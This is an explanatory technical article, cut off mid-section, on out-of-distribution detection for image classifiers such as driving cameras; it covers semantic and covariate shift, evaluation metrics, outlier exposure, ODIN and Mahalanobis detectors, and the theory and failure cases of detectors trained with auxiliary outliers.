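# Detecting new objects and changed conditions without outlier data, and the limits of supervised out-of-distribution detectors

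## What are semantic shift and covariate shift, and how is a detector scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier assigns every picture to one of its known classes, often with high confidence, even when the picture shows something that belongs to none of them. A detector works alongside the model and decides which inputs the model should refuse or pass to a human. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) date the name to 2017 and survey the field along with the closely related fields of anomaly detection, novelty detection, open set recognition and outlier detection. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and all other inputs are OOD, however they differ.

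Suppose a driving camera's software learned to recognise roads, cars and pedestrians from Cityscapes, a public set of annotated city-street images taken in clear weather. A wooden pallet in the lane is a semantic shift, because the scene contains something absent from the training labels. The software can only give the pallet a wrong label, such as road or car. Fog is a covariate shift, because it changes the scene's appearance, making familiar cars look pale and flat, while the correct labels stay the same. When the pallet appears in fog, both shifts happen at once.

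Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested detectors on datasets for each of these situations, treating the Cityscapes training images as normal. For lost cargo, they used the dataset from *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016), which has 2,104 annotated frames and 37 types of obstacle, including pallets and footballs, filmed in 13 street settings. The dataset was motivated by road debris, which caused a reported 25,000 crashes a year in the United States as of 2004. For foggy streets, they used images from *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017), which added artificial fog to Cityscapes. For the combination, they used SegmentMeIfYouCan, which has unfamiliar objects in bad weather, and the Indian Driving Dataset, where the streets, traffic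 and weather all differ from those of Cityscapes.

### The two shifts, formally

Write $X$ for the image and $Y$ for its correct label. The training data come from a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$, which factors into $P(X)$, how often each kind of image turns up, and $P(Y|X)$, how probable each label is given the image. Let $P'$ be the distribution that the camera meets in use. Under covariate shift,

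$$P'(X) \neq P(X), \qquad P'(Y|X) = P(Y|X).$$

Foggy Cityscapes shows what this looks like in practice. Sakaridis and colleagues computed each foggy pixel from the clear one with a standard optical model,

$$I = R\,t + L\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta \ell},$$

where $R$ is the light from the clear scene, $L$ the brightness of the surrounding air, $\ell$ the distance to the object and $\beta$ the thickness of the fog. The fraction $t$ of the object's light reaches the camera, and the glow of the fog fills in the rest. Meteorologists speak of fog when visibility drops below one kilometre, which puts $\beta$ at about 0.003 per metre or more. At that lower limit a car 100 metres away still sends 74% of its light to the camera. The 550 most carefully prepared foggy images kept their detailed Cityscapes annotations unchanged, since the street under the fog is the same street.

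*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) defines semantic shift as the appearance of classes that are not in the training set. If $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{ID}}$ is the set of labels known from training, the new labels lie in $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{test}} \setminus \mathcal{Y}_{\text{ID}}$. Yang and colleagues write semantic shift as $P'(Y) \neq P(Y)$ and add that OOD images should share no labels with the training data. Without that condition, a change in the frequency of a known class, such as more bicycles than usual on a Sunday, would also count as semantic shift.

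Other surveys define semantic shift differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) defines it as a change in $P(Y|X)$, whether or not $P(X)$ also changes, and gives the example of a fox shown to a classifier trained only on dogs and cats. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides semantic shift into label shift, such as when a new class appears, and concept shift, in which the images stay the same but their correct labels change. If a new traffic law reclassified electric scooters from toys to vehicles, for example, the streets would look the same, so a detector that examines images could not detect the change. For detection, the workable definition of semantic shift is therefore the narrow one, a class or object absent from the training labels.

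The benchmark datasets fit these definitions imperfectly. Keser and colleagues describe the conditions in Lost and Found as matching those of Cityscapes, but Pinggera and colleagues chose its streets partly for their strong changes in lighting, irregular road profiles and varied road surfaces. A detector that flags a Lost and Found frame may therefore have reacted to the lighting as well as to the lost cargo. Some scenes can't be assigned to only one kind of shift. Snow covering a road, for example, is both a new appearance and a new substance.

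### Where the terms come from

"Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009), Amos Storkey credits "covariate shift" to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Storkey gives an example in which $x$ is a person's smoking habits and $y$ is whether that person develops lung cancer within five years. A ban on smoking in public changes $P(x)$, how common each habit is, but not $P(y|x)$, the risk that goes with a given habit. A correct model of $P(y|x)$ therefore needs no change. Shimodaira was concerned with models too simple to be correct everywhere. He weighted each training example by $P'(x)/P(x)$, where $P'(x)$ is the distribution of inputs in the new data, so that the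 model fits best in the regions where the new data will fall.

OOD research borrowed the term "covariate shift" and loosened it in two ways. One concerns $P(Y|X)$. Storkey classes changes of lighting as domain shift, in which the camera records an underlying scene $x_0$ as $x = f(x_0)$ and the map $f$ changes. The relation between scene and label stays the same, but the relation between *recorded image* and label may change. A mid-grey patch that meant asphalt at noon can mean a white van at dusk. Thick fog has the same effect. With $\beta$ ten times the minimum, only 5% of the light from a car 100 metres away reaches the camera, so pixels that show almost nothing but fog are still labelled "car". When OOD researchers say that the label stays the same, they therefore mean the label of the scene, which is a weaker condition than an unchanged $P(Y|X)$.

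OOD researchers also loosen the term by letting the inputs move further. Shimodaira's weights make sense only where the training density $P(x)$ is above zero, meaning that the training data contain some examples like the new ones. But Jaziri and colleagues describe covariate shift as test inputs reaching regions that the training data do not cover at all, and their examples include changes of sensor and background. Yang and colleagues include changes of artistic style and adversarial examples (images altered to fool a classifier). While statisticians mostly use the term for a change in how often familiar inputs occur, OOD researchers mostly use it for a change to inputs that hardly occurred before, which are the ones a detector has some chance of singling out.

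Most work on OOD detection has aimed only at semantic shift. Yang and colleagues observe that researchers usually read "distribution" as the distribution of labels and use covariate shift to test whether a model still performs well. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject covariate-shifted inputs. The older field of anomaly detection uses "sensory anomaly detection" for changed appearance and "semantic anomaly detection" for new classes, and the follow-up survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) keeps these terms.

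### Why one model might catch both

Covariate shift changes $P(X)$ by definition. Semantic shift changes it as a consequence. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the images the camera now meets show a new class $c$, and that the rest are as before. Then

$$P'(X) = (1-\alpha)\,P(X) + \alpha\,P(X|c),$$

and this equals $P(X)$ only if pictures of the new class follow exactly the same distribution as the old pictures did. Pallets on the road do not. A model of $P(X)$ alone, fitted to the training images without any knowledge of pallets or fog, might therefore give a low probability to both. Keser and colleagues build their method on this idea, and Yang and colleagues give the same shared change in $P(X)$ as the reason why most methods for sensory anomalies also work for semantic ones.

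The argument has a gap, because it is about distributions and a detector judges one image at a time. Jaziri and colleagues state the task as a hypothesis test of whether a single sample $x$ came from $P$ or from something else. If the car moves to a city with more drizzle than the training set had, $P(X)$ has changed, but each drizzly frame may look like many frames in the training set, in which case no single frame is enough to detect the change. A density model can help only with images that fall where the training data are sparse. Whether images of pallets and fog fall there depends on how the model represents them, and has to be tested empirically.

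### Near and far

Researchers also sort OOD data by difficulty. Near-OOD images resemble the training classes, and far-OOD images do not. For the driving camera, a type of delivery van missing from the training set would be near-OOD, and a photograph of a kitchen would be far-OOD. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses the terms this way, for semantically similar and unrelated data, and reports that one family of methods, which learns without class labels, did well on far-OOD data and poorly on near-OOD data. An average over both would have hidden this difference.

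Some papers also define near-OOD and far-OOD by the two shifts, but their definitions contradict each other. In the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD data have only semantic shift, while far-OOD data also have an obvious covariate shift. In *FlowCon* (2024), far-OOD data have only semantic shift, while near-OOD data have both. The two papers also disagree about a standard pair of test sets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. *OpenOOD* treats CIFAR-100 as near-OOD for a model trained on CIFAR-10, while *FlowCon* calls the pair mixed. A "far-OOD" result in one paper can therefore measure something different from a "far-OOD" result in another. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) describes the *OpenOOD* split by how similar the images are to the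 ID data, semantically or visually. This reading is safer because near and far then describe only the distance from the ID data, and semantic and covariate are kept for the kind of difference.

### Score, threshold and error rates

Nearly every detector gives an image a single score and compares it with a threshold. In the convention of Keser and colleagues, a higher score means that the image looks more like the training data, so the detector accepts images above the threshold and rejects those below it. With a higher threshold, the detector accepts fewer images containing pallets but also rejects more ordinary street scenes.

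FPR95 is the fraction of OOD images a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. Suppose a test set has 100 ID images and 100 OOD images. The evaluator lowers the threshold until the detector accepts 95 of the ID images, then counts how many OOD images it accepts at that threshold. If it accepts 16, the FPR95 is 16/100, or 0.16. Keser and colleagues report this value for their best detector on Lost and Found, which means it accepts about one in six of the images with cargo on the road. FPR stands for "false positive rate". ID images count as the positives here, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts, and a false alarm, where it rejects an ID image, is a false negative.

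FPR95 is measured with the false alarm rate fixed at 5%, but when outliers are rare, most alarms can still be false. If 100 of 10,000 frames show something OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 0.16 catches 84 of them, but it also rejects 5% of the 9,900 ordinary frames, which makes 495 false alarms. Only about one alarm in seven is real. The FPR95 would be the same if half the frames were outliers. Researchers often also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which does depend on the proportion of outliers.

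AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The evaluator varies the threshold across all its values, plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted, and takes the area under the curve. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image, with a tie counting as half. For example, 100 ID images and 100 OOD images form 10,000 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.95 means that 9,500 of them are in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 is worse than guessing and means that the detector tends to score OOD images higher than ID images.

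AUROC and FPR95 can diverge considerably. Keser and colleagues paired the largest ResNet version of CLIP, an image encoder trained on pictures matched with text, with a Gaussian mixture, a density made up of several bell-shaped clusters. Its AUROC was 0.94 on both Lost and Found and Cityscapes images with artificially inserted objects, but its FPR95 was 0.23 on Lost and Found and 0.53 on the inserted objects. AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use in a car. FPR95 depends on a single threshold, which is set by the lowest-scoring ID images, so a few odd but legitimate street scenes can lower it enough that many outliers are accepted as ID.

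### What a detector learns from

Detectors differ most in their training data. Some learn only from ID images, which for the driving camera are the Cityscapes photographs without their annotations. These detectors are typically density models, which assign a probability density to each new image or to its features, the vector of numbers that a neural network's inner layers compute from the image. That density is the ID score.

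Classifier-based detectors also use the class labels. An ordinary classifier learns to tell the known classes apart, and the detector checks its outputs or features for signs that an input is out of distribution. Yang and colleagues trace OOD detection back to a very simple method, which uses the probability of the classifier's most probable class as the score. The classifier has seen no outliers and was not trained to recognise them.

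Developers can also collect auxiliary outliers, which are pictures from outside the training distribution, and show them to the detector as examples of what to reject. The camera's builders might add photographs of furniture and farm animals to the street scenes, and train the network to assign equal probability to every class for the added photographs.

The literature uses "supervised" both for training with class labels and for training with OOD examples. Genç et al. use "supervised objectives" in the first sense, as do Jaziri and colleagues, while Keser and colleagues criticize methods that need "supervision with OOD samples". Hodge and colleagues define supervised detectors as those that learn from data labelled ID or OOD, but they include the favourite-class probability, which needs no OOD examples. *OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Seifi, Chumerin and Olmeda Reino, 2023)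 uses "supervised" to refer to class labels, but its method also trains with auxiliary outliers, or with artificial ones mixed from ID features when no real ones are available.

Here, a supervised OOD detector is one that its builders trained or tuned with auxiliary outliers, because what matters for unforeseen shifts is whether someone had to supply examples of them. Class labels alone do not make a detector supervised, since the label "car" carries no information about pallets or fog.

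## Why do supervised detectors need examples of outliers?

Suppose the driving camera's builders train a neural network to accept or reject images, and show it only Cityscapes frames, all marked "accept". A network that accepts every image makes no errors on these frames, and neither does one that accepts street scenes and rejects everything else, so the training data provide no basis for preferring the second. Training can produce the first network, which is useless, by raising one constant in the final layer until the output is close to "accept" for any input.

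Density models avoid this problem because their total probability is fixed at 1, so raising the density on street scenes lowers it somewhere else. Classifier-based detectors avoid it because the network has another task to learn, such as telling cars from pedestrians. A network that learns "accept" and "reject" directly has neither constraint, so it needs training examples that it should reject.

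### What the outliers teach

Let $d(x)$ be the network's output, between 0 for "reject" and 1 for "accept", and let $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ be the densities of the ID images and the auxiliary outliers. With equal numbers of each, the usual training loss (cross-entropy) is on average

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\int \big[\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\log d(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)\log(1-d(x))\,\big]\,dx.$$

A sufficiently flexible network can choose $d(x)$ separately for every image, so the loss can be minimised one image at a time. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p_{\text{in}}(x)/d(x) = p_{\text{out}}(x)/(1-d(x))$, and therefore

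$$d^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

A supervised detector's ideal output depends partly on the outlier distribution. For example, suppose a foggy street frame has an ID density of 1 in some arbitrary unit. If the auxiliary outliers are photographs of furniture and farm animals, its density among them might be 0.01, and the ideal detector outputs 0.99. If the builders add many foggy landscapes and that density rises to 9, the ideal output for the same frame drops to 0.1, even though the ID data are unchanged.

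Where both densities are zero, the formula gives 0/0. No training example lies there, so the loss doesn't constrain the output, which depends on how the network extrapolates. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends outliers whose distribution covers the whole input space. It also shows that the proportion of outliers in training doesn't matter for an ideal detector. With $\lambda$ outliers for each ID image, the output becomes $p_{\text{in}}/(p_{\text{in}}+\lambda p_{\text{out}})$, which still ranks images by the ratio $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the ranking, so they stay the same.

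If the outliers are uniform noise, $p_{\text{out}}$ is the same for every image, so the ideal supervised detector ranks images by $p_{\text{in}}$ alone. A perfect density model would therefore rank images the same way as a perfect detector trained to tell photographs from static. Bitterwolf and colleagues take this as a reason why densities over raw pixels work poorly, since learning to recognise static helps little with detecting photographs of unfamiliar things.

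### Outlier exposure

Nobody can collect every possible outlier to train a detector on. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, called training on outliers intractable for this reason. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, expected a large and varied sample to be enough, because a network could learn cues from it that also apply to outliers it had never seen.

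They started from an ordinary classifier with $K$ classes, whose output $f_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$. They then trained it further on labelled ID images and unlabelled outliers together, minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x')\Big].$$

The left-hand term is the usual classification loss for an image $x$ with label $y$. The right-hand term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, $1/K$, for an outlier $x'$. With ten classes, an outlier that gets 0.1 for each class adds a loss of 2.30 before weighting, while one that gets 0.91 for "truck" and 0.01 for each of the others adds 4.15. Here $\lambda$ is the weight on the right-hand term, not a ratio of class sizes, and was set to 0.5 for images. After training, the detector uses the probability of the most probable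 class as its score, as the simplest classifier-based detector does. The extra training raised the classification error rate on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%.

For small images, Hendrycks and colleagues took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing every picture also found in the CIFAR sets. For larger images they used a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. They chose $\lambda$ using a different set of outliers, which consisted of random noise and ID images damaged by, for example, shuffling tiles or inverting colours. The test outliers were therefore not used in training or tuning.

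The results were a large advance at the time. Averaged over eight sets of test outliers, the AUROC of the CIFAR-10 classifier rose from 0.89 to 0.98. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, it rose from 0.67 to 0.91. The paper defines FPR95 as the share of *ID* images rejected when the detector catches 95% of the outliers, which is the reverse of the definition Keser and colleagues use. By that measure, false alarms on CIFAR-10 fell from 35% to 9.5%. The training outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers closely. Training a house-number classifier with everyday photographs as outliers also made it better at rejecting icons and emojis, and its false alarms fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

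The averages don't show how little the outlier examples helped in near-OOD cases. When the CIFAR-100 classifier had to reject CIFAR-10 images, false alarms fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. When the scene classifier had to reject 69 kinds of scene missing from its training set, they rose from 87.3% to 87.5%. Millions of varied web images did almost nothing to help it distinguish familiar scenes from slightly unfamiliar ones.

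The choice of auxiliary set mattered in other ways too:

- **Artificial outliers did worse than real ones.** When the outliers were images distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. Images from a generative network raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.88 to 0.90, against 0.97 with real photographs.
- **Variety mattered more than quantity.** For a CIFAR-10 classifier, outliers from 10 of the CIFAR-100 classes gave an average AUPR of 78.5%. Outliers from 30 classes gave 85.1%, but going up to 50 classes added only 0.2 points. A sample of 50,000 of the 80 million web images worked nearly as well as more of them.
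- **Outliers that were too easy taught shortcuts.** In the text experiments, detection improved significantly when the outlier text was processed to look more like the ID text. Otherwise the network could tell the two apart by superficial cues.

Hendrycks and colleagues also applied the method to a density model of CIFAR-10 images, using a loss that pushed the log-density of each outlier below that of an ID image by a set margin. Before this training, the model mostly gave house-number photographs a higher density than CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 0.16. After it, the AUROC was 0.76. The score was still called a density, but the detector was now supervised because it had been trained on outliers.

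### An extra class for outliers

A more direct way to use the same outliers is to add one more class, $K+1$, to the classifier and label every outlier with it. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this "reject class" and found that it worked less well than their own method. Bitterwolf and colleagues analyzed what each approach would learn under ideal conditions and found the two closely related.

The only quantities needed are $q(x)$, the probability that the image is ID, which is the ideal $d^*(x)$ derived above, and $m(x)$, the probability of the most likely known class given that the image is ID. A detector with an extra class can use either one minus the probability of that class, which is $q(x)$, or the largest probability among the known classes, which is $q(x)\,m(x)$.

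Outlier exposure has no place to put "outlier" except in the known classes themselves. Its ideal output is therefore a blend, with the true class probabilities weighted by $q(x)$ and the uniform target weighted by $1-q(x)$. The largest class probability is then

$$q(x)\Big[m(x)-\frac{1}{K}\Big]+\frac{1}{K}.$$

Energy-based detection, in which a classifier's raw outputs are trained to give ID images and outliers different overall levels, reduces to $q(x)$ as well.

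These results all describe a perfectly trained network with unlimited data, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also compared networks trained in practice. They used the same type of network and the same training schedule throughout, with CIFAR-10 as ID data. They took the auxiliary outliers from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, because the owners of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn it over offensive content. The table gives FPR95 as Keser and colleagues use the term.

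| Detector | Ideal score | Average over seven unseen test sets | CIFAR-100 | New images from OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, no outliers | $m$ | 53.0% | 60.4% | 63.7% |
| Extra class | $q$ | 18.8% | 72.0% | 0.05% |
| Extra class | $q\,m$ | 16.5% | 55.2% | 1.7% |
| Outlier exposure | $q(m-1/K)+1/K$ | 15.2% | 54.1% | 3.5% |

The detector that relies on $q$ alone is almost perfect on new images from the collection it was trained to reject, but on CIFAR-100 it is worse than a plain classifier that has never seen an outlier. The formula predicts this if OpenImages contains few images like those in CIFAR-100, because $q$ can be high wherever the auxiliary outliers are sparse. Multiplying by $m$ helps because $m$ comes from the ID classes and does not depend on the choice of outliers. Training on outliers mattered far more than which of these losses was used. Across five combinations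 of ID data and auxiliary outliers, the methods in the last three rows each accepted between 19% and 20% of test outliers on average, compared with 61% for the plain classifier.

The methods can still give different results, as a hypothetical case from Bitterwolf and colleagues shows. A classifier has to name which of 20 countries issued a one-euro coin, but one side of the coin is the same in every country. The auxiliary outliers are poker chips. For a photograph of the common side, the correct output is a probability of 0.05 for each country. Outlier exposure trains the network to give the same output for a poker chip, so its score can't separate the coin from the chip. With an extra class, $q\,m$ is about 0.05 for the coin and 0 for the chip. This difference matters when some ID images could belong to any of the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend $q\,m$ as the safest choice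 when little is known about the application.

### Outliers used only for tuning

Some detectors don't train a network on outliers but still need them to choose their settings. ODIN, proposed by Liang and colleagues, takes an ordinary trained classifier and changes how the score is computed. It divides the classifier's raw outputs by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities. It also shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the highest class probability. This shift tends to widen the gap between ID images and outliers by raising the scores of ID images more.

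Neither step requires an outlier, but Liang and colleagues used outliers to choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$. For each set of test outliers, they held out 1,000 images, tried 10 temperatures and 21 sizes of shift, and kept the pair with the lowest FPR95. They then tested on the rest of the same set. In one comparison, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and cropped pictures from a small version of ImageNet as outliers, FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

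Liang and colleagues checked whether the choice of tuning set affected ODIN's results, and mostly it did not. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, six of the seven tuning sets, including pure noise, gave identical results on every test set. Tuning on the seventh, cropped pictures of scenes, raised the FPR95 on one of the other sets from 7.5% to 14.9%. This is decent evidence that ODIN wasn't just fitted to its test sets, at least for CIFAR-10.

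The Mahalanobis detector gives a less comforting picture. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted a Gaussian distribution to the features of each ID class, with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ common to all classes. If $f(x)$ is the feature vector of an image and $\mu_c$ the average for class $c$, the score is

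$$M(x) = \max_c\,-\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c),$$

which is the negative squared distance to the nearest class, measured relative to the spread of the features. So far this uses only ID data. But the full detector computes such a score at several layers of the network and adds them up with weights. To find the weights, Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier (a logistic regression) to separate ID images from outliers, using a validation set with 1,000 images from each pair of ID and outlier datasets. This is the accept-or-reject learner from the start of the section, with a handful of layer scores as its input instead of an image.

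Because real outliers might not be available, Lee and colleagues repeated the tuning with adversarial versions of the ID images. In 13 of 18 combinations of network, ID data and outliers, the share of outliers caught fell by less than five percentage points or not at all. In the other five, it fell by 20 points or more. The worst case was a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, where the detector caught 91.9% of outliers after tuning on real ones and 41.9% after tuning on adversarial images. In the same test, ODIN fell from 62.7% to 12.2%, below the 20.3% of the plain classifier it was meant to improve.

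So in some cases much of the reported performance came from having the right outliers. Both detectors are supervised in their original form. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) later removed the need for outliers when choosing the shift.

### Can any method do without assumptions about outliers?

The failure of "accept everything" affects one type of learner, and a cleverer algorithm might avoid it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether any algorithm could learn from ID data alone and still be reliable whatever outliers it encounters. Their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends a 2022 conference paper.

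In their setting, an algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled ID images and picks a detector from a set $\mathcal{H}$, such as all the functions that a certain neural network can express. The detector then faces a mixture $D$ of ID images and outliers. Its risk $R_D$ is its average loss on that mixture, counting both misclassified ID images and missed outliers. OOD detection is *learnable* for a collection of possible mixtures if there is one algorithm for which

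$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n)\to 0,$$

holds for every mixture $D$ in the collection. In words, with enough ID data the algorithm must come arbitrarily close to the best available detector, and it must do so for every outlier distribution in the collection without having seen any of them. Fang and colleagues also define a version in which AUROC takes the place of risk.

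Ordinary classification can be learnable with no restriction on the data distribution, but OOD detection can't, because ID images and outliers may overlap. Suppose 10% of a camera's ID frames are hazy, and half of the frames it meets in use are outliers. In one city, haze completely hides the unfamiliar object in every outlier, so the outliers look like any other hazy frames. The best detector there rejects all hazy frames, which means it wrongly rejects 5% of all frames. In another city, the outliers are all clear pictures of unfamiliar objects, and the best detector accepts hazy frames and makes no errors. The ID training data are the same for both cities, no matter how much is collected, so the algorithm has to treat hazy frames the same way in both. If it accepts them, it misses every outlier in the first city, and if it rejects them, it wrongly rejects 5% of all frames in the second.

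Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection with fully connected neural networks is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. With finitely many inputs and enough data, the algorithm will eventually have seen every ID input that occurs with any noticeable frequency, and it can reject the rest. With infinitely many inputs, there are always gaps between the training examples, and a gap may contain rare ID inputs or outliers. There are finitely many digital images, but the number of possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels has about 7,400 digits, so no training set will ever come close to covering them.

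Detectors work in many experiments, so Fang and colleagues look for restrictions on the possible mixtures that make learning possible. For example, they give a necessary and sufficient condition for the case where only finitely many ID distributions can occur. They interpret their theory to mean that detection is learnable for images when the outliers clearly differ from the ID data in both meaning and style (far-OOD data). They also conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their outliers always have labels from outside the training set, so their definition of risk covers new objects such as pallets but not changed conditions such as fog. The AUROC version, however, depends only on how the two sets of images are distributed, and the haze argument applies to any kind of outlier that a detector is supposed to reject.

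The negative results depend partly on how learnability is defined. Fang and colleagues require a single rate $\epsilon(n)$ that holds for every mixture in the collection. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also consider non-uniform learnability, in which the amount of data needed may vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under this weaker requirement, and the paper gives concrete algorithms for the cases where learning is possible. This does not help with the hazy camera, because the two cities need different detectors and no amount of ID data can show which city the camera is in. Auxiliary outliers from the right city would solve the problem, but someone has to know the city before collecting them.

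## What happens when the outliers met in use differ from those in training?

Suppose that each input is a single number $x$, that the ID data follow the normal distribution $N(0,1)$, and that the auxiliary outliers follow $N(4,1)$. An ideal supervised detector ranks inputs by the density ratio $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$, whose logarithm is

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)} = -\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{(x-4)^2}{2} = 8-4x.$$

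The two densities are equal at $x=2$, so the detector accepts everything below 2 and rejects everything above it. Suppose an outlier appears at $x=-4$. It is as far from the ID mean as the typical training outlier, and only about one ID input in 30,000 falls that low. But the log-ratio there is 24, so the detector accepts it with an output that differs from 1 by less than one part in ten billion. More data from the same two distributions would not help, because the detector is already ideal for separating them.

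With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID inputs, the detector accepts 0.9% of outliers from $N(4,1)$ and nearly all outliers from $N(-4,1)$. For the second group the AUROC is 0.002, far worse than guessing. A detector that used the ID density alone would accept 2.1% of either group, so training on outliers improves detection slightly on the expected side and makes it fail on the other.

A second example has ID data that is standard normal in two dimensions, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The training outliers are again centered at 4 along $x_1$, but have the same distribution as the ID data along $x_2$. The log-ratio is still $8-4x_1$, which does not depend on $x_2$. Outliers shifted only along $x_2$ therefore have the same score distribution as ID data, and the AUROC is 0.5. This is probably the more common kind of failure with images, because they have many dimensions, and the training outliers leave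 out far more directions than the ones exactly opposite to them.

### Training on cups and skyscrapers

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, produced such a failure with the extra-class method. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on two classes of CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines. They gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "OOD". Then they tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. They measured how closely each test class resembled the training classes by comparing the class names using BERT, a language model that turns words into vectors.

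The network detected bottles and cans, which resemble the training outliers, but did not reliably detect hamsters and mice, which are closer to the ID classes. In training, it only had to separate porcupines and keyboards from cups and skyscrapers, not porcupines from other small animals, and a hamster falls on the porcupine's side of that boundary. The similarity measure is a little suspect for mice, because the word "mouse" is also close to "keyboard" in its computing sense, while the mice in CIFAR-100 are animals.

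Training on a broad range of outliers can make up for a good deal of mismatch with the outliers met later. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained an extra class on the broad OpenImages collection, and it did well on average against unseen outliers, though not on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues conclude that an extra class works only when the training outliers are very similar to those met later, but this is too strong as a general claim because it rests on the extreme case of two outlier classes.

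### Outlier exposure and changed conditions

Li and colleagues also measured a side effect in their second experiment. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on outliers. The outliers came from the TIN-597 image set, and the results are averages over three runs.

They tested detection on six datasets with semantic shift: CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, house numbers, textures, photographs of places, and the handwritten digits of MNIST. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of them but not on MNIST, probably because the digits differ so much from natural images, according to the paper. Being far from the ID data therefore did not guarantee detection, even though a person would find a white digit on a black background about the easiest of these outliers to spot.

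Li and colleagues tested accuracy on known classes whose images differed from the training data. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 images damaged in 15 ways, including fog, snow, blur and noise, while STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain the same kinds of object from other sources. Outlier exposure lowered the classifier's accuracy on these covariate-shifted sets by over 10%. It also significantly lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where Hendrycks and colleagues had found almost no change. The size of the drop probably depends on the training setup, since Hendrycks and colleagues added outliers to an already trained classifier, while Li and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with a different outlier set.

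The uniform targets can explain the loss, but not in the most obvious way. Blending the true class probabilities with the uniform target, as an ideal network does, does not change which class comes first, so such a network would lose no accuracy at all. But the blend shrinks the margin. Take a foggy picture of a car, with ten classes, a true probability of 0.91 for "car" and 0.01 for each of the others. If the probability $q$ that the image is ID is only 0.1, the blended output is

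$$0.1\times 0.91+0.9\times 0.1=0.181$$

for "car" and 0.091 for each of the others. The lead has shrunk from 0.90 to 0.09, and errors of five percentage points on two classes are enough to change the label. A real network makes errors of this size easily, especially on images unlike its training data.

A foggy car gets a low $q$ if the outliers include many foggy or blurred scenes. Outliers such as wheelbarrows may also lower $q$ less directly, because the network learns from them that wheels alone are weak evidence for "car", and in fog the wheels may be most of what is visible. Li and colleagues give the general reason, that the training enforces high uncertainty over a large and diverse set of inputs, but their experiment does not separate these mechanisms. The loss is worth accepting if the camera's builders care more about detection than about robustness.

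### Moving the outliers during training

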